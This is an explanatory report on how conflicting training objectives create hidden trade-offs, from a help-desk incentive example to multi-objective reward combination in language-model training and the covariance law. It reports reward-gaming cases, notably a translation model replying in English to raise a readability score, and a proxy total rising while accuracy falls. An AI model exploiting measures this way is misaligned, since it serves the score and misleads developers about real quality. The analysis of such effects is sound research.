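# Conflicting training objectives and the hidden trade-offs they produce

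## Objectives, measures and kinds of conflict

A hidden trade-off occurs when pursuing one objective causes a loss on another that the measures in use do not show. It can arise wherever someone wants several things from people or a machine but can check only some of them. Managers run into it when they set targets for their staff, and AI developers run into it when they train a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, to be both useful and safe. Management researchers have written about the organisational version since at least the 1950s, and much of their vocabulary also fits trained models.

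### A help desk with two instructions

For example, the manager of a company's computer help desk might tell technicians to close tickets (the records of customers' requests) quickly and to solve customers' problems. The desk's software might record how long each ticket takes to close and a satisfaction score from a survey that customers receive when the ticket closes, while nobody records whether the repair still works a week later.

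Speed and solved problems are the manager's objectives, the things she wants whether or not anyone can measure them. Closing time and the satisfaction score are measures, observable quantities she uses in place of the objectives when she judges the work. The manager is the principal because she sets the objectives, and the technicians are her agents because they act on them. If the company replaced the technicians with a chat assistant and used the satisfaction score to adjust it, the score would also become a training signal, the number used to change a learned system during training.

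Suppose that a technician has 480 minutes in a day and can work in any of three ways. The figures are invented.

| Minutes per ticket | Tickets closed per day | Share solved for good | Problems solved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 16 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| 24 | 20 | 95% | 19 |

For these two objectives, spending 16 minutes on a ticket is better than spending 24, because it is faster and solves more problems a day. Choosing between 12 and 16 minutes involves a trade-off, because 12 minutes is faster but leaves seven problems a day unsolved. Those two options form the trade-off frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier. It is the set of outcomes where one objective can't be improved without worsening another.

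Now the manager presses for shorter closing times, and the technicians cut their average from 16 minutes to 12. The satisfaction score hardly changes, because customers fill in the survey before the fault comes back. The trade-off is hidden because each technician solves seven fewer problems a day and neither recorded measure reflects the drop.

The same move could be sound management. Suppose a network failure brings in 40 requests per technician. The manager, who knows that half of the quick repairs will not last, decides that everybody should have a working computer today and a proper repair next week. She gives up the same seven solved problems, but does so openly, for something she wants more. The move is a distortion only if the agents' behaviour settles at a point that the principal would not have chosen had she seen both what was gained and what was lost.

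### Where conflicts come from

In this report, a conflict is a situation in which no available behaviour is best for every objective. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that it is logically impossible to maximise several quantities together unless each is a monotonic transformation of the others, so that all of them rank every option in the same order. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) quotes this argument at the start of its study of organisations with many goals. Taken literally, the argument is slightly too strong, because two objectives can rank most options differently and still agree on the best one, as when a technician recognises a fault immediately and repairs it permanently in two minutes. But such an option may not exist, for any of three different reasons.

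Some objectives are logically incompatible. Suppose the help desk's rules require technicians to do whatever a caller asks and also forbid them to open an account to anyone but its owner. When a caller asks for a colleague's password, no amount of skill or staffing can satisfy both rules. The principal should decide which rule takes priority. If she doesn't, each technician will have to decide, and they probably won't all choose the same rule.

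Other objectives conflict because they compete for a scarce resource. The choice between 12 and 16 minutes exists because a working day has only 480 minutes. More staff, or a tool that finds faults faster, would push the frontier outwards and allow more of both objectives. A language model's capacity is limited by its fixed number of adjustable values and its developers' fixed training budget, so it may not learn everything well. Extra resources ease this kind of conflict but seldom end it, and until they arrive the principal has to pick a point on the frontier.

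Some objectives conflict only because of the way people measure or label them. If the clock on a repair ticket keeps running while the technician waits for the customer to confirm that the repair worked, asking for confirmation takes a minute but adds a day to the recorded closing time, so technicians stop asking. The conflict between speed and solving problems disappears once the manager stops the clock during the wait. Labels can create the same kind of conflict for a language model. If the people who judge helpfulness reward any full answer, while the people who judge safety mark down any mention of poisonous gas, a plain warning about which cleaning products not to mix will get a high mark from one group and a low mark from the other. The answer is both helpful and safe, so the conflict comes from the judges' instructions.

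Misdiagnosing a conflict leads to a wasted or harmful remedy. Hiring more technicians would not resolve the conflict over the colleague's password. If the fault lies in how time is measured, ruling that speed comes before confirmation means fewer solved problems for no gain. To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether the conflict would remain if time and capacity were unlimited, and whether it would remain if the principal could see everything the agent did and its results. A conflict that would remain in both cases is probably one of logic. Real conflicts are often mixtures, and then a better measure removes part of the problem and leaves the rest for the principal to decide.

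Ethiraj and Levinthal study how weakly related goals create conflicts even for a single person who wants exactly what the organisation wants and has all the same information. They separate this from the problem economists usually study, in which principals and agents have different interests, for instance an owner who wants profit and an employee who wants an easy day. The distinction matters for trained models because one can describe the conflicts in their training without assuming that a model wants anything.

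### How a language model is trained

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually train it in stages, each with its own training signal.

In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token throughout an enormous collection of text. At each position, they compare the model's prediction with the actual next token, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The gradient determines the direction and strength of each parameter's adjustment. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and command of language, but it does not make the model a reliable assistant, because the text includes bad advice as well as good.

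Fine-tuning on examples comes next. The procedure is much the same, but the text is now a far smaller set of sample conversations, which people or other models wrote to show the replies the developers want.

Examples run out quickly, and judging a reply is often easier than writing one. Developers therefore collect comparisons: a person, or another AI model, reads two replies to the same request and picks the better. From many such choices they train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score. In a common version, the gap between two scores determines how probable it is that a judge would prefer reply A to reply B:

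P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by two points, the judge has about an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the reward model to make its probabilities match the judges' choices.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because the language model can otherwise learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. For tasks with checkable answers, they may replace the reward model with an automatic test, such as running a program the model has written.

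When a language model is trained on human preferences, a single judgment can combine several objectives. A judge who prefers a courteous answer with a small error to a curt correct one records only that preference, so the data don't show that the judge traded accuracy for courtesy. A reward model then learns to predict such choices, and its score serves as a proxy for the judges' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for what the developers wanted. If the developers later test the finished model by asking similar judges which replies they prefer, the test will tend to miss whatever the judges overlooked during training.

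Training on one objective can also worsen performance on another when the two don't conflict and both could have improved. This is called interference, and it happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. For example, training a model to give shorter replies may also disturb the parameters it uses for arithmetic, although a model could give short replies and still do arithmetic well. Similarly, help desk technicians who spend three months reading from a script to close tickets quickly may get out of practice at diagnosis. Interference leaves the system short of the frontier, which is the limit that conflict between objectives imposes. Changing how the training is done, such as by mixing in practice on the neglected skill, can therefore fix interference without the principal giving up anything she wants.

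### Ridgway, Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, summarises a 1956 article in which V. F. Ridgway described the organisational version of this problem. Ridgway began with single measures. A public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Using several measures, as Peter Drucker had recommended two years earlier, leaves employees to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite measure, which is a weighted sum of the separate measures, sets that trade-off in advance and so makes employees less tempted to neglect one measure to improve another. But Ridgway reported that a composite used by the US Air Force led to tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews. These were accounts of particular cases,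 and Ridgway concluded that researchers did not yet understand well enough how measures affect behaviour.

Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in a 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. According to Ethiraj and Levinthal, his main insight was that imperfect measurement misdirects effort even when the interests of the people involved do not diverge.

In the same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Later writers generalised the remark into a law about targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the law now covers several distinct ways in which optimising a metric further becomes useless or harmful. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to the prediction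 models lenders use to allocate consumer credit, and finds that statisticians who ignore the costs of manipulation build models that serve society less well than they could.

The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the 1970s: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, which officers could raise by not recording a complaint until they had solved it.

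Austin (1996), in *Measuring and managing performance in organizations*, considers Campbell's pessimism justified, at least where measures are imperfect and people can use the results for more than one purpose. He distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform managers, but argues that organisations can rarely keep the two apart. Staff know they are being measured, doubt any promise about how the numbers will be used, and prepare to be judged by them. A learned system differs because a score that developers keep out of training does not affect the model's parameters, however often they look at it. The difference shrinks once developers use the score to choose which of several trained versions to keep, because the score then affects the final product.

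### What conflict adds to one bad measure

Goodhart's remark and the story of the employment office both concern a single measure that diverges from its objective. A better measure would, at least in principle, solve that problem, but it would not fully solve the problems that a conflict between objectives adds.

One of these is that the recorded gain can be perfectly genuine. When police officers hold back complaints, the improvement in the clearance rate is false, and an audit of the rate could expose it. When technicians shorten their calls, closing times really do fall. An auditor who checked every timestamp would find nothing wrong, because the loss sits under an objective that the timestamps do not concern. (Why effort drifts towards the measured objective in the first place is a question for which economists have a formal model, and a later section sets it out.)

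Even with good measures of every objective, the principal would still have to decide how to trade one against another. If the manager began counting repairs that fail within a week, she would see the loss of seven solved problems a day, but she would still have to decide how many minutes of waiting a solved problem is worth. If she does not set that exchange rate, it will depend on the agents' habits or on how the bonus is calculated.

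Adding measures can also cause problems. Marshall Meyer, whom Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, found that large firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated organisations whose members pursued many weakly related goals and could not weigh a gain on one against a loss on another. Members could no longer find changes that improved performance across all the goals, so they kept doing what they were already doing. Such changes become rarer as goals are added. If a change has an even chance of helping each goal, independently of the others, it has a one in four chance of helping both of two goals, but only about a one in a thousand chance of helping all of ten. This inertia grew worse as members' tasks became more dependent on one another. It eased when managers gave everyone a single goal, gave each department a different one, or switched the goal from time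 to time, and performance improved across the full set of goals.

This result comes from a simulation and depends on the assumption that people cannot make compensating trades. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend the assumption with work in psychology and behavioural economics, which makes it reasonable for overloaded managers. It fits a language model in training much less well. Developers commonly combine scores into one number, a step called scalarization, and training can then lower one score whenever the weighted gain on another is larger. The typical danger is therefore that training continues to raise the total, rather than freezing, while an objective with no score of its own can decline without lowering that total.

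## How several objectives become one training signal

Each training step moves a model's parameters in a single direction, so developers who want several things from a model have to combine these objectives into one update. Every way of combining them determines how much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another, even if nobody chose that weighting.

Suppose developers want a model to answer mathematics questions accurately and briefly, and they score every answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for brevity. The table shows hypothetical scores for three kinds of answer.

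| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Medium and half correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

### Weighted sums and dented frontiers

The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

combined score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

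Here r₁ is an answer's score on the first objective and w₁ is that objective's weight. According to *SAW* (2026), which proposes changing the weights during training, standard practice is to fix them in advance. Developers then explicitly choose how the objectives trade off. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, a one-point gain in brevity offsets a 1.5-point loss in accuracy, whether accuracy is high or already poor.

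The total doesn't show how many points came from each objective. With equal weights, the half-correct answer and the wrong one both score 0.50, so a developer who looks only at the total can't tell them apart.

A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. The half-correct answer is on the trade-off frontier because it is briefer than the long answer and more accurate than the short one, but no pair of weights selects it. The long answer outscores it whenever the weight on accuracy is above 0.375, and the short answer outscores it whenever that weight is below 0.5. Every weight meets at least one of those conditions.

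A graph of accuracy against brevity shows why. Answers with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the last answer it touches wins. The half-correct answer lies below the straight line joining the other two, so the moving line always reaches it before at least one of them. Changing the weights changes the line's slope, but one of the other two answers still scores higher.

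How much this matters depends on whether the developers care about averages or single answers. A model that gave the long and short answers equally often would average 0.5 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, which beats the half-correct answer. But a user who asks one question may prefer a dependable partial answer to an even chance of a wrong one. A weighted sum also won't keep the model at that mixture, because almost any weights will train it to always give one answer or the other.

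Multiplying the scores is one way to favor compromises that a weighted sum would never rank first, such as the half-correct answer. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists the formula, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With both weights at 0.5, the long answer scores about 0.45, the half-correct one 0.50 and the wrong one 0. The developers still choose the weights, but the trade-off now depends on the scores too. With equal weights, a small improvement counts more on the lower score. However, every completely wrong answer scores zero, so training can't distinguish brief wrong answers from long ones.

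### Worst scores and minimum standards

Developers can also score each answer by its worst shortfall. This is the Tchebycheff rule, after the Russian mathematician Chebyshev:

combined score = −(the largest of wₘ × (zₘ − rₘ) over all objectives m)

Here zₘ is a target for objective m. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) sets it to the best score seen so far in training. If both targets and both weights are 1, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for the long answer, 1 for the wrong answer and 0.5 for the half-correct answer, so the rule selects the half-correct one.

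The weights and targets together determine which shortfall is the worst, and only that shortfall affects the score. An answer with accuracy 0.5 and brevity 0.9 gets the same score as the half-correct answer in the table, whose brevity is only 0.5. Brevity could therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the training signal, and developers would notice only if they tracked brevity separately.

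With a constraint, the developers name one objective to maximise and a minimum standard for the others. They might ask for the highest average accuracy at an average brevity of at least 0.6. The training procedure enforces the standard with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price written λ:

combined score = accuracy + λ × brevity

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + step × (0.6 − average brevity)

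Training increases the weight of the length penalty while answers exceed the length limit and decreases it when they are under the limit. Safe RLHF, covered in a later section, uses this method to limit harm.

Developers set the standard for brevity, and the training procedure finds the weight on brevity needed to meet it. If only the long and short answers are available, the model must give each half the time to average 0.6 on brevity. A weight of 1.25 balances the two answers, because both then have a total score of 1.25. Even a standard of 0.6 cuts average accuracy from 1 to 0.5, and raising it by another 0.1 would cut accuracy by a further 0.125. Developers who check only whether the model meets the standard won't see that loss of accuracy. An average standard also hides how unevenly the model meets it. In this example, half the users get a full solution and the other half get a wrong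 answer.

### Mixed data and successive stages

Developers often combine objectives without writing a formula for them, by mixing examples of each in one training set. Training lowers the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the examples. With two kinds of example, the average loss is

average loss = share₁ × loss₁ + share₂ × loss₂

Mixing examples for different objectives in one dataset also produces a weighted sum, in which each objective's weight is its share of the examples. Whoever assembles the data sets the trade-off between objectives, and may do so by accident if one kind of example was easier to collect.

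An objective's share of the training examples can also be a misleading measure of its weight in training. Suppose a training set holds 90,000 helpful replies of 400 tokens each and 10,000 refusals of 40 tokens each. Refusals are 10% of the examples, but if the training code averages the loss over tokens, as much of it does, they carry only about 1.1% of the weight. Someone who relied on the share of examples would overestimate the weight of refusals by a factor of about nine.

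Training for one objective after another, in successive stages, hides the rate further. How much of the first objective survives depends on the length of the second stage, the size of its steps and any penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In the last stage of RLHF, training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The developers choose β, which sets how much reward justifies a given departure from earlier behaviour. The penalty doesn't depend on which objective the departure affects, so a change that ruins the model's arithmetic can incur the same penalty as a harmless change of phrasing. If nobody scores the first objective during the second stage, any decline in it will go unnoticed until someone tests for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026),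 in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, cite OpenAI's report of such a decline, known as an alignment tax, in which training that improved some desired behaviours made the model worse at others.

### Conflicting gradients

Developers can also compute a separate gradient for each objective and merge the gradients instead of the scores. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a step along either one worsens the other's objective.

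In an example model with two parameters, the first objective improves fastest in the direction (3, 0) and the second in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The table shows how much each objective changes per unit of step size, for very small steps, under three ways of merging these directions.

| Method | Update | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the gradients | (2.2, 0.6) | +6.60 | −1.40 |
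| PCGrad | (1.08, 2.04) | +3.24 | +0.36 |
| MGDA | (0.07, 0.46) | +0.22 | +0.22 |

Adding the two gradients worsens the second objective because the first gradient is much longer. If each gradient kept its direction but were one unit long, their sum would improve both objectives. Two objectives can therefore both improve even when their gradients conflict.

PCGrad, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds what is left. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2009, takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small enough step along that average improves every objective unless the average is zero, in which case no direction improves them all and the model has reached a Pareto-critical point.

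With MGDA, the gradients determine how much one objective is traded for another. Chen and colleagues point out that the method is often too conservative and may stop at an arbitrary Pareto-critical point, whatever balance the developers wanted. A later method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), stays near the average gradient but adjusts it to help the objective that would improve least. Chen and colleagues found that in language models this correction could overshoot and favour objectives the developers had given little weight. Their version caps each objective's part in the correction at its chosen weight. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, it converges only to points that are both critical for the weighted loss and Pareto-critical. They also report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

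### The covariance law

Calculating a gradient for every objective takes a lot of compute in a large model. Lu and Jiang derive a test that needs only the scores of answers the model already gives.

For a given question, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, s(y) that answer's combined score and r(y) its score on one objective. Lu and Jiang consider an update that raises the average combined score while paying a KL penalty for changing the probabilities. The best such update is

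new p(y) = p(y) × e^(η·s(y)) / Z

where η is the step size and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the step is small, e^(η·s) is close to 1 + η·s, and Z is close to 1 + η·s̄, where s̄ is the average combined score before the update. Dividing one by the other gives

new p(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η·(s(y) − s̄)]

An answer therefore becomes more probable if its combined score is above average. To find the effect on the single objective, multiply each answer's change in probability by r(y) and add up the results:

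change in average r ≈ η × [average of (r × s) − (average of r) × (average of s)]

The part in square brackets is the covariance of r and s. It is positive if answers that score well on this objective also tend to have high combined scores. Averaging over all questions gives the covariance law: to first order (ignoring terms in η² and smaller), an objective improves only if its reward covaries positively with the combined score.

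With a weighted sum of two scores, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ × Var(r₁) + w₂ × Cov(r₁, r₂)

The first part always helps the objective, by an amount that depends on the objective's weight and how much its score varies between answers (the variance, Var). The second part hurts the objective if answers that do well on the other objective tend to do badly on this one.

#### A worked example

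Suppose a model gives the long correct answer 70% of the time and the short wrong one 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 0.70 and average brevity is 0.44. The variance of accuracy is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its covariance with brevity is −0.168.

With weights of 0.5 on both accuracy and brevity, the covariance of accuracy with the combined score is 0.105 − 0.084 = +0.021, so training favours the correct answer. With 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the covariance is 0.084 − 0.1008 = −0.0168, and training favours the wrong one. The sign changes at weights of about 0.444 on accuracy and 0.556 on brevity, a ratio that matches the Lagrange multiplier of 1.25 on brevity.

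The law is a good approximation here. With a step size of 1 at the second weighting, it predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.0168 in the first step, and the exact formula gives 0.0171.

The small drop in accuracy at each step builds up. The wrong answer scores 0.60 and the correct one 0.52, so each step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.08, or about 1.083. Those odds start at 3 to 7 and reach about 23 to 1 after fifty steps, by which point accuracy has fallen from 0.70 to about 0.04. Meanwhile, the combined score rises from 0.544 to about 0.597. A developer who tracked only the combined score would see steady improvement and miss the fall in accuracy.

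A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit the damage without changing its direction. Fifty steps of size 1 give the same result as maximising the combined score in one go with the penalty weight β at 0.02. With β at 0.1, accuracy would settle at about 0.51.

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also involve a trade-off. After fifty steps, accuracy is above 0.99, but brevity has fallen from 0.44 to about 0.20. With only these two answers available, the covariances of accuracy and brevity with the combined score always have opposite signs, so no choice of weights can improve both.

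That changes if the model sometimes gives a short correct answer. Suppose 1% of its answers are short and correct, scoring 1 on accuracy and 0.9 on brevity, and 69% are long and correct. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, accuracy first falls from 0.70 to about 0.63, because short wrong answers are far more common than short correct ones and gain more probability. Then short correct answers become dominant, and accuracy reaches about 0.97 by step twenty. The covariance depends on the answers the model currently gives, so its sign can flip during training.

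The recovery depends on finding an answer that is both short and correct. Lu and Jiang sample a group of sixteen answers to each question. An answer the model gives 1% of the time appears in about one group in seven, but one it gives 0.01% of the time appears in about one in 625. In the second case, training may settle on wrong answers before it has found enough short, correct ones to learn from. This would be interference rather than conflict, because an answer that meets both objectives exists.

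The law also covers objectives that nobody scores. Such an objective has a weight of zero, so it changes only through its covariance with the scored objectives. Suppose that 60% of the long answers warn the reader about a doubtful step and none of the short ones do. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the share of answers with a warning falls from 42% to about 2% in fifty steps. At equal weights, it rises to about 60%. The developers caused both changes by choosing weights for two other objectives, neither of which measures warnings.

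### Testing the law on small models

Lu and Jiang tested eight ways of combining objectives on three small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained each model on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, to be accurate, concise and clear. They used simple rules to score each answer 0 or 1 on each objective.

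The researchers compared their own method with seven existing ones: a fixed weighted sum, dynamic weighting, GradNorm (which balances the sizes of the gradients), a Lagrange multiplier, MGDA, the Tchebycheff rule and PAMA (an adaptation of MGDA to language models). For the main results they used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. They then repeated the comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, scores each one against the group's average and limits how far a single update can go.

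Both Qwen2.5 models showed interference between accuracy, conciseness and clarity under all seven existing methods. With some methods, accuracy fell early while conciseness and clarity made easy gains, as happened with GradNorm on the base model and the fixed weighted sum on the instruction-tuned one. Others preserved accuracy but made little progress on the other two objectives, as happened with the Lagrange multiplier on the base model and PAMA on the instruction-tuned one. Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures. Since the objectives and data were the same, the failures on the older models probably don't reflect a logical conflict between the objectives.

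The gradients didn't conflict much either. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between them throughout training and found them mostly at or below 90 degrees in all three models. This is puzzling, because a small enough step along a weighted sum of gradients that don't conflict can't lower any of the objectives. One possible explanation is that the law describes a step in the probabilities of answers, and a step in the parameters can have a different effect. Another is that the gradients may have conflicted at some steps. A third is that the accuracy curves come from test questions rather than the training batches. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

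To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang prove a separate result about when training on the combined score will maximize it. The result requires that the model already give the best answer enough probability, that this answer have a high combined score, and that the gradients from different tokens not cancel out. These conditions fit the example of the rare short correct answer. But Lu and Jiang don't measure these quantities in the three models, so this explanation of why Qwen3 did better remains a hypothesis. Even if the combined score reaches its maximum, a single objective can decline along the way.

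#### Adjusting the weights by covariance

Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), turns the law into a controller. After each update, it takes four steps:

1. Measure the covariance between each objective's reward and the weight that training gave to each answer.
2. Smooth this value over recent batches.
3. Compare it with a target for that objective.
4. If it is below the target, raise the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall.

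At their settings, a shortfall of 0.1 lasting 100 steps would multiply an objective's weight by about 1.65. The calculation takes little extra compute because it reuses scores that training has already produced.

In the main runs, CTWA gave the best balance of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Its accuracy did not decline on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and on the two Qwen2.5 models it was slightly less accurate than the Lagrange multiplier but more accurate than all the other methods. Under GRPO, three existing methods kept higher accuracy than CTWA on the Qwen2.5 models, but at least two of them did worse on conciseness or clarity. The third, the Tchebycheff rule, collapsed completely under REINFORCE.

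The comparison covers only three small models from one family, and all the questions are mathematical. The rewards are simple rules, which are much easier to apply than a judgement of whether advice is helpful or safe. Lu and Jiang show only smoothed curves, with no table of final scores. They also say that the three objectives matter equally, but they set CTWA's covariance target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others, and the accuracy weight grew much faster than the rest. Some of CTWA's advantage may therefore come from a preference for accuracy that the equal-weight methods lacked.

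CTWA moves the exchange rate from the weights to the covariance targets, where a reader is less likely to look for it. In the two-answer example, no weights give both objectives a positive covariance, so CTWA couldn't meet both targets and the outcome would depend on how the developers had set them. CTWA can correct interference, but developers still have to decide how to resolve a real conflict. It also can't protect an objective that nobody scores, because it needs a reward to calculate the covariance.

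### What gets lost when developers add rewards first

The covariance formula includes the variance of each score, so an objective's influence depends on that variance as well as on its weight. A score that varies widely between answers will count for more than one with the same weight that hardly varies.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how the scale of a reward affects its influence on training in GRPO. If two unrelated rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. Training then almost ignores the first reward, despite the developers' choice of equal weights, because the two scoring tools use different scales.

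Ichihara and colleagues saw the result when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability tool gave high scores to text without difficult Japanese words. In one example the model replied in English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and average accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so the sum of the two went up. Yet GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, chose the new translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

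When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. The sum of the two was lower than under plain GRPO, but GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect judge, but it responded to a loss that the sum did not show.

Unequal spread in scores also distorts methods that don't change the model's parameters. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes a system that scores candidate text for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty while a model is writing. According to the paper's theory, with equal weights and no correction for spread, harmlessness has about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

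#### Different results, same signal

Adding rewards together before normalizing them also erases differences between answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each combined score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

When GRPO combines several rewards, it can give an answer that passes two tests the same training signal as one that passes only one. This happens, for example, with two answers per group and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, so their totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first answer fails both and the second passes both, so their totals are 0 and 2. After GRPO normalizes the totals within each group, the training signal in both groups is about −0.71 for the worse answer and +0.71 for the better one.

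GDPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, adjusts each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the better answer gets 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. But if three answers each pass exactly one test, two of them the first and one the second, each answer's two adjusted rewards are exact opposites, so at equal weights they cancel out and leave no signal. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who give this case as one where GDPO would keep a signal.

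The GDPO paper reports that GDPO did better than GRPO in most tests. Each method trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens, and the models were then tested on several problem sets, including the difficult AIME competition. Before this training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B got 29.8% of the AIME problems right and went over the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5%, and accuracy barely changed, at 29.4%.

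Both methods reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME, from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. On MATH, an easier set of problems, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9% with either method. Someone who tested only on MATH would have concluded that shortening the answers barely affected accuracy.

#### When weights fail to set priorities

Weights can also fail because some objectives are much easier to learn than others. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly full score for length within about 100 steps, and accuracy dropped during those steps.

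Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on length had little effect over much of the range they tested. Developers may therefore think they have set priorities when the model's behavior has barely changed. With the weight on correctness kept at 1, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 shifted the share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers over the length limit by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

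Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward so that a short answer got credit only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. The length weight also had a more predictable effect. The covariance law suggests that this works because a wrong answer no longer gets a reward for being short, so the length reward no longer conflicts with accuracy. In the worked example, the same change would give the short wrong answer a combined score of zero, and training would favour the correct answer at any weights.

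Other researchers haven't reproduced GDPO's advantage. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two base models to answer correctly and within a length limit. In their GDPO runs, Qwen3-8B-Base kept 99.99% of its answers within the limit, but its average accuracy on five problem sets fell from 33.3% before training to 14.7%. Training on the sum of the rewards instead gave 46.3% accuracy, with 98.7% of answers within the limit. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base showed the same pattern.

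Adjusting each reward separately can't be the whole cause, because a version that did this without GDPO's final rescaling reached 45.4% on the larger model. The rescaling or some other setting may be responsible. Jiang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which gives more weight to rewards with a wider spread. It had the best balance on both models, with 47.5% accuracy and 99.9% of answers within the limit on the larger one. Algebraically, it ranks the answers in a group exactly as a plain weighted sum does and changes only the size of the update. The two groups disagree on whether a wide spread is a distortion to remove or useful information about where the model can still improve. It could be either, since a score may vary widely because the answers really differ or only because of the scale its designers chose.

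## Why effort moves to what is measured

The covariance law shows how a score that nobody trains on can fall while training raises the others. Economists had already found a similar result for employees. They asked how strongly an employer should reward a task she can measure when the same employee also does a task she can't. The answer depends on how the tasks compete for the employee's effort, and part of it applies to trained models.

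### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when standard models implied that employers should tie pay to any results they can measure. Those models explained weak incentives mainly by employees' dislike of income that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added a second explanation by modeling an employee with more than one task. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the tests leave out.

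The help desk can illustrate the model with two tasks. A technician puts effort t₁ into closing tickets quickly and effort t₂ into repairs that last. The manager has a noisy measure of the first and no measure of the second:

x = t₁ + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance σ². The manager pays a bonus at rate a on top of a fixed amount b:

pay = a·x + b

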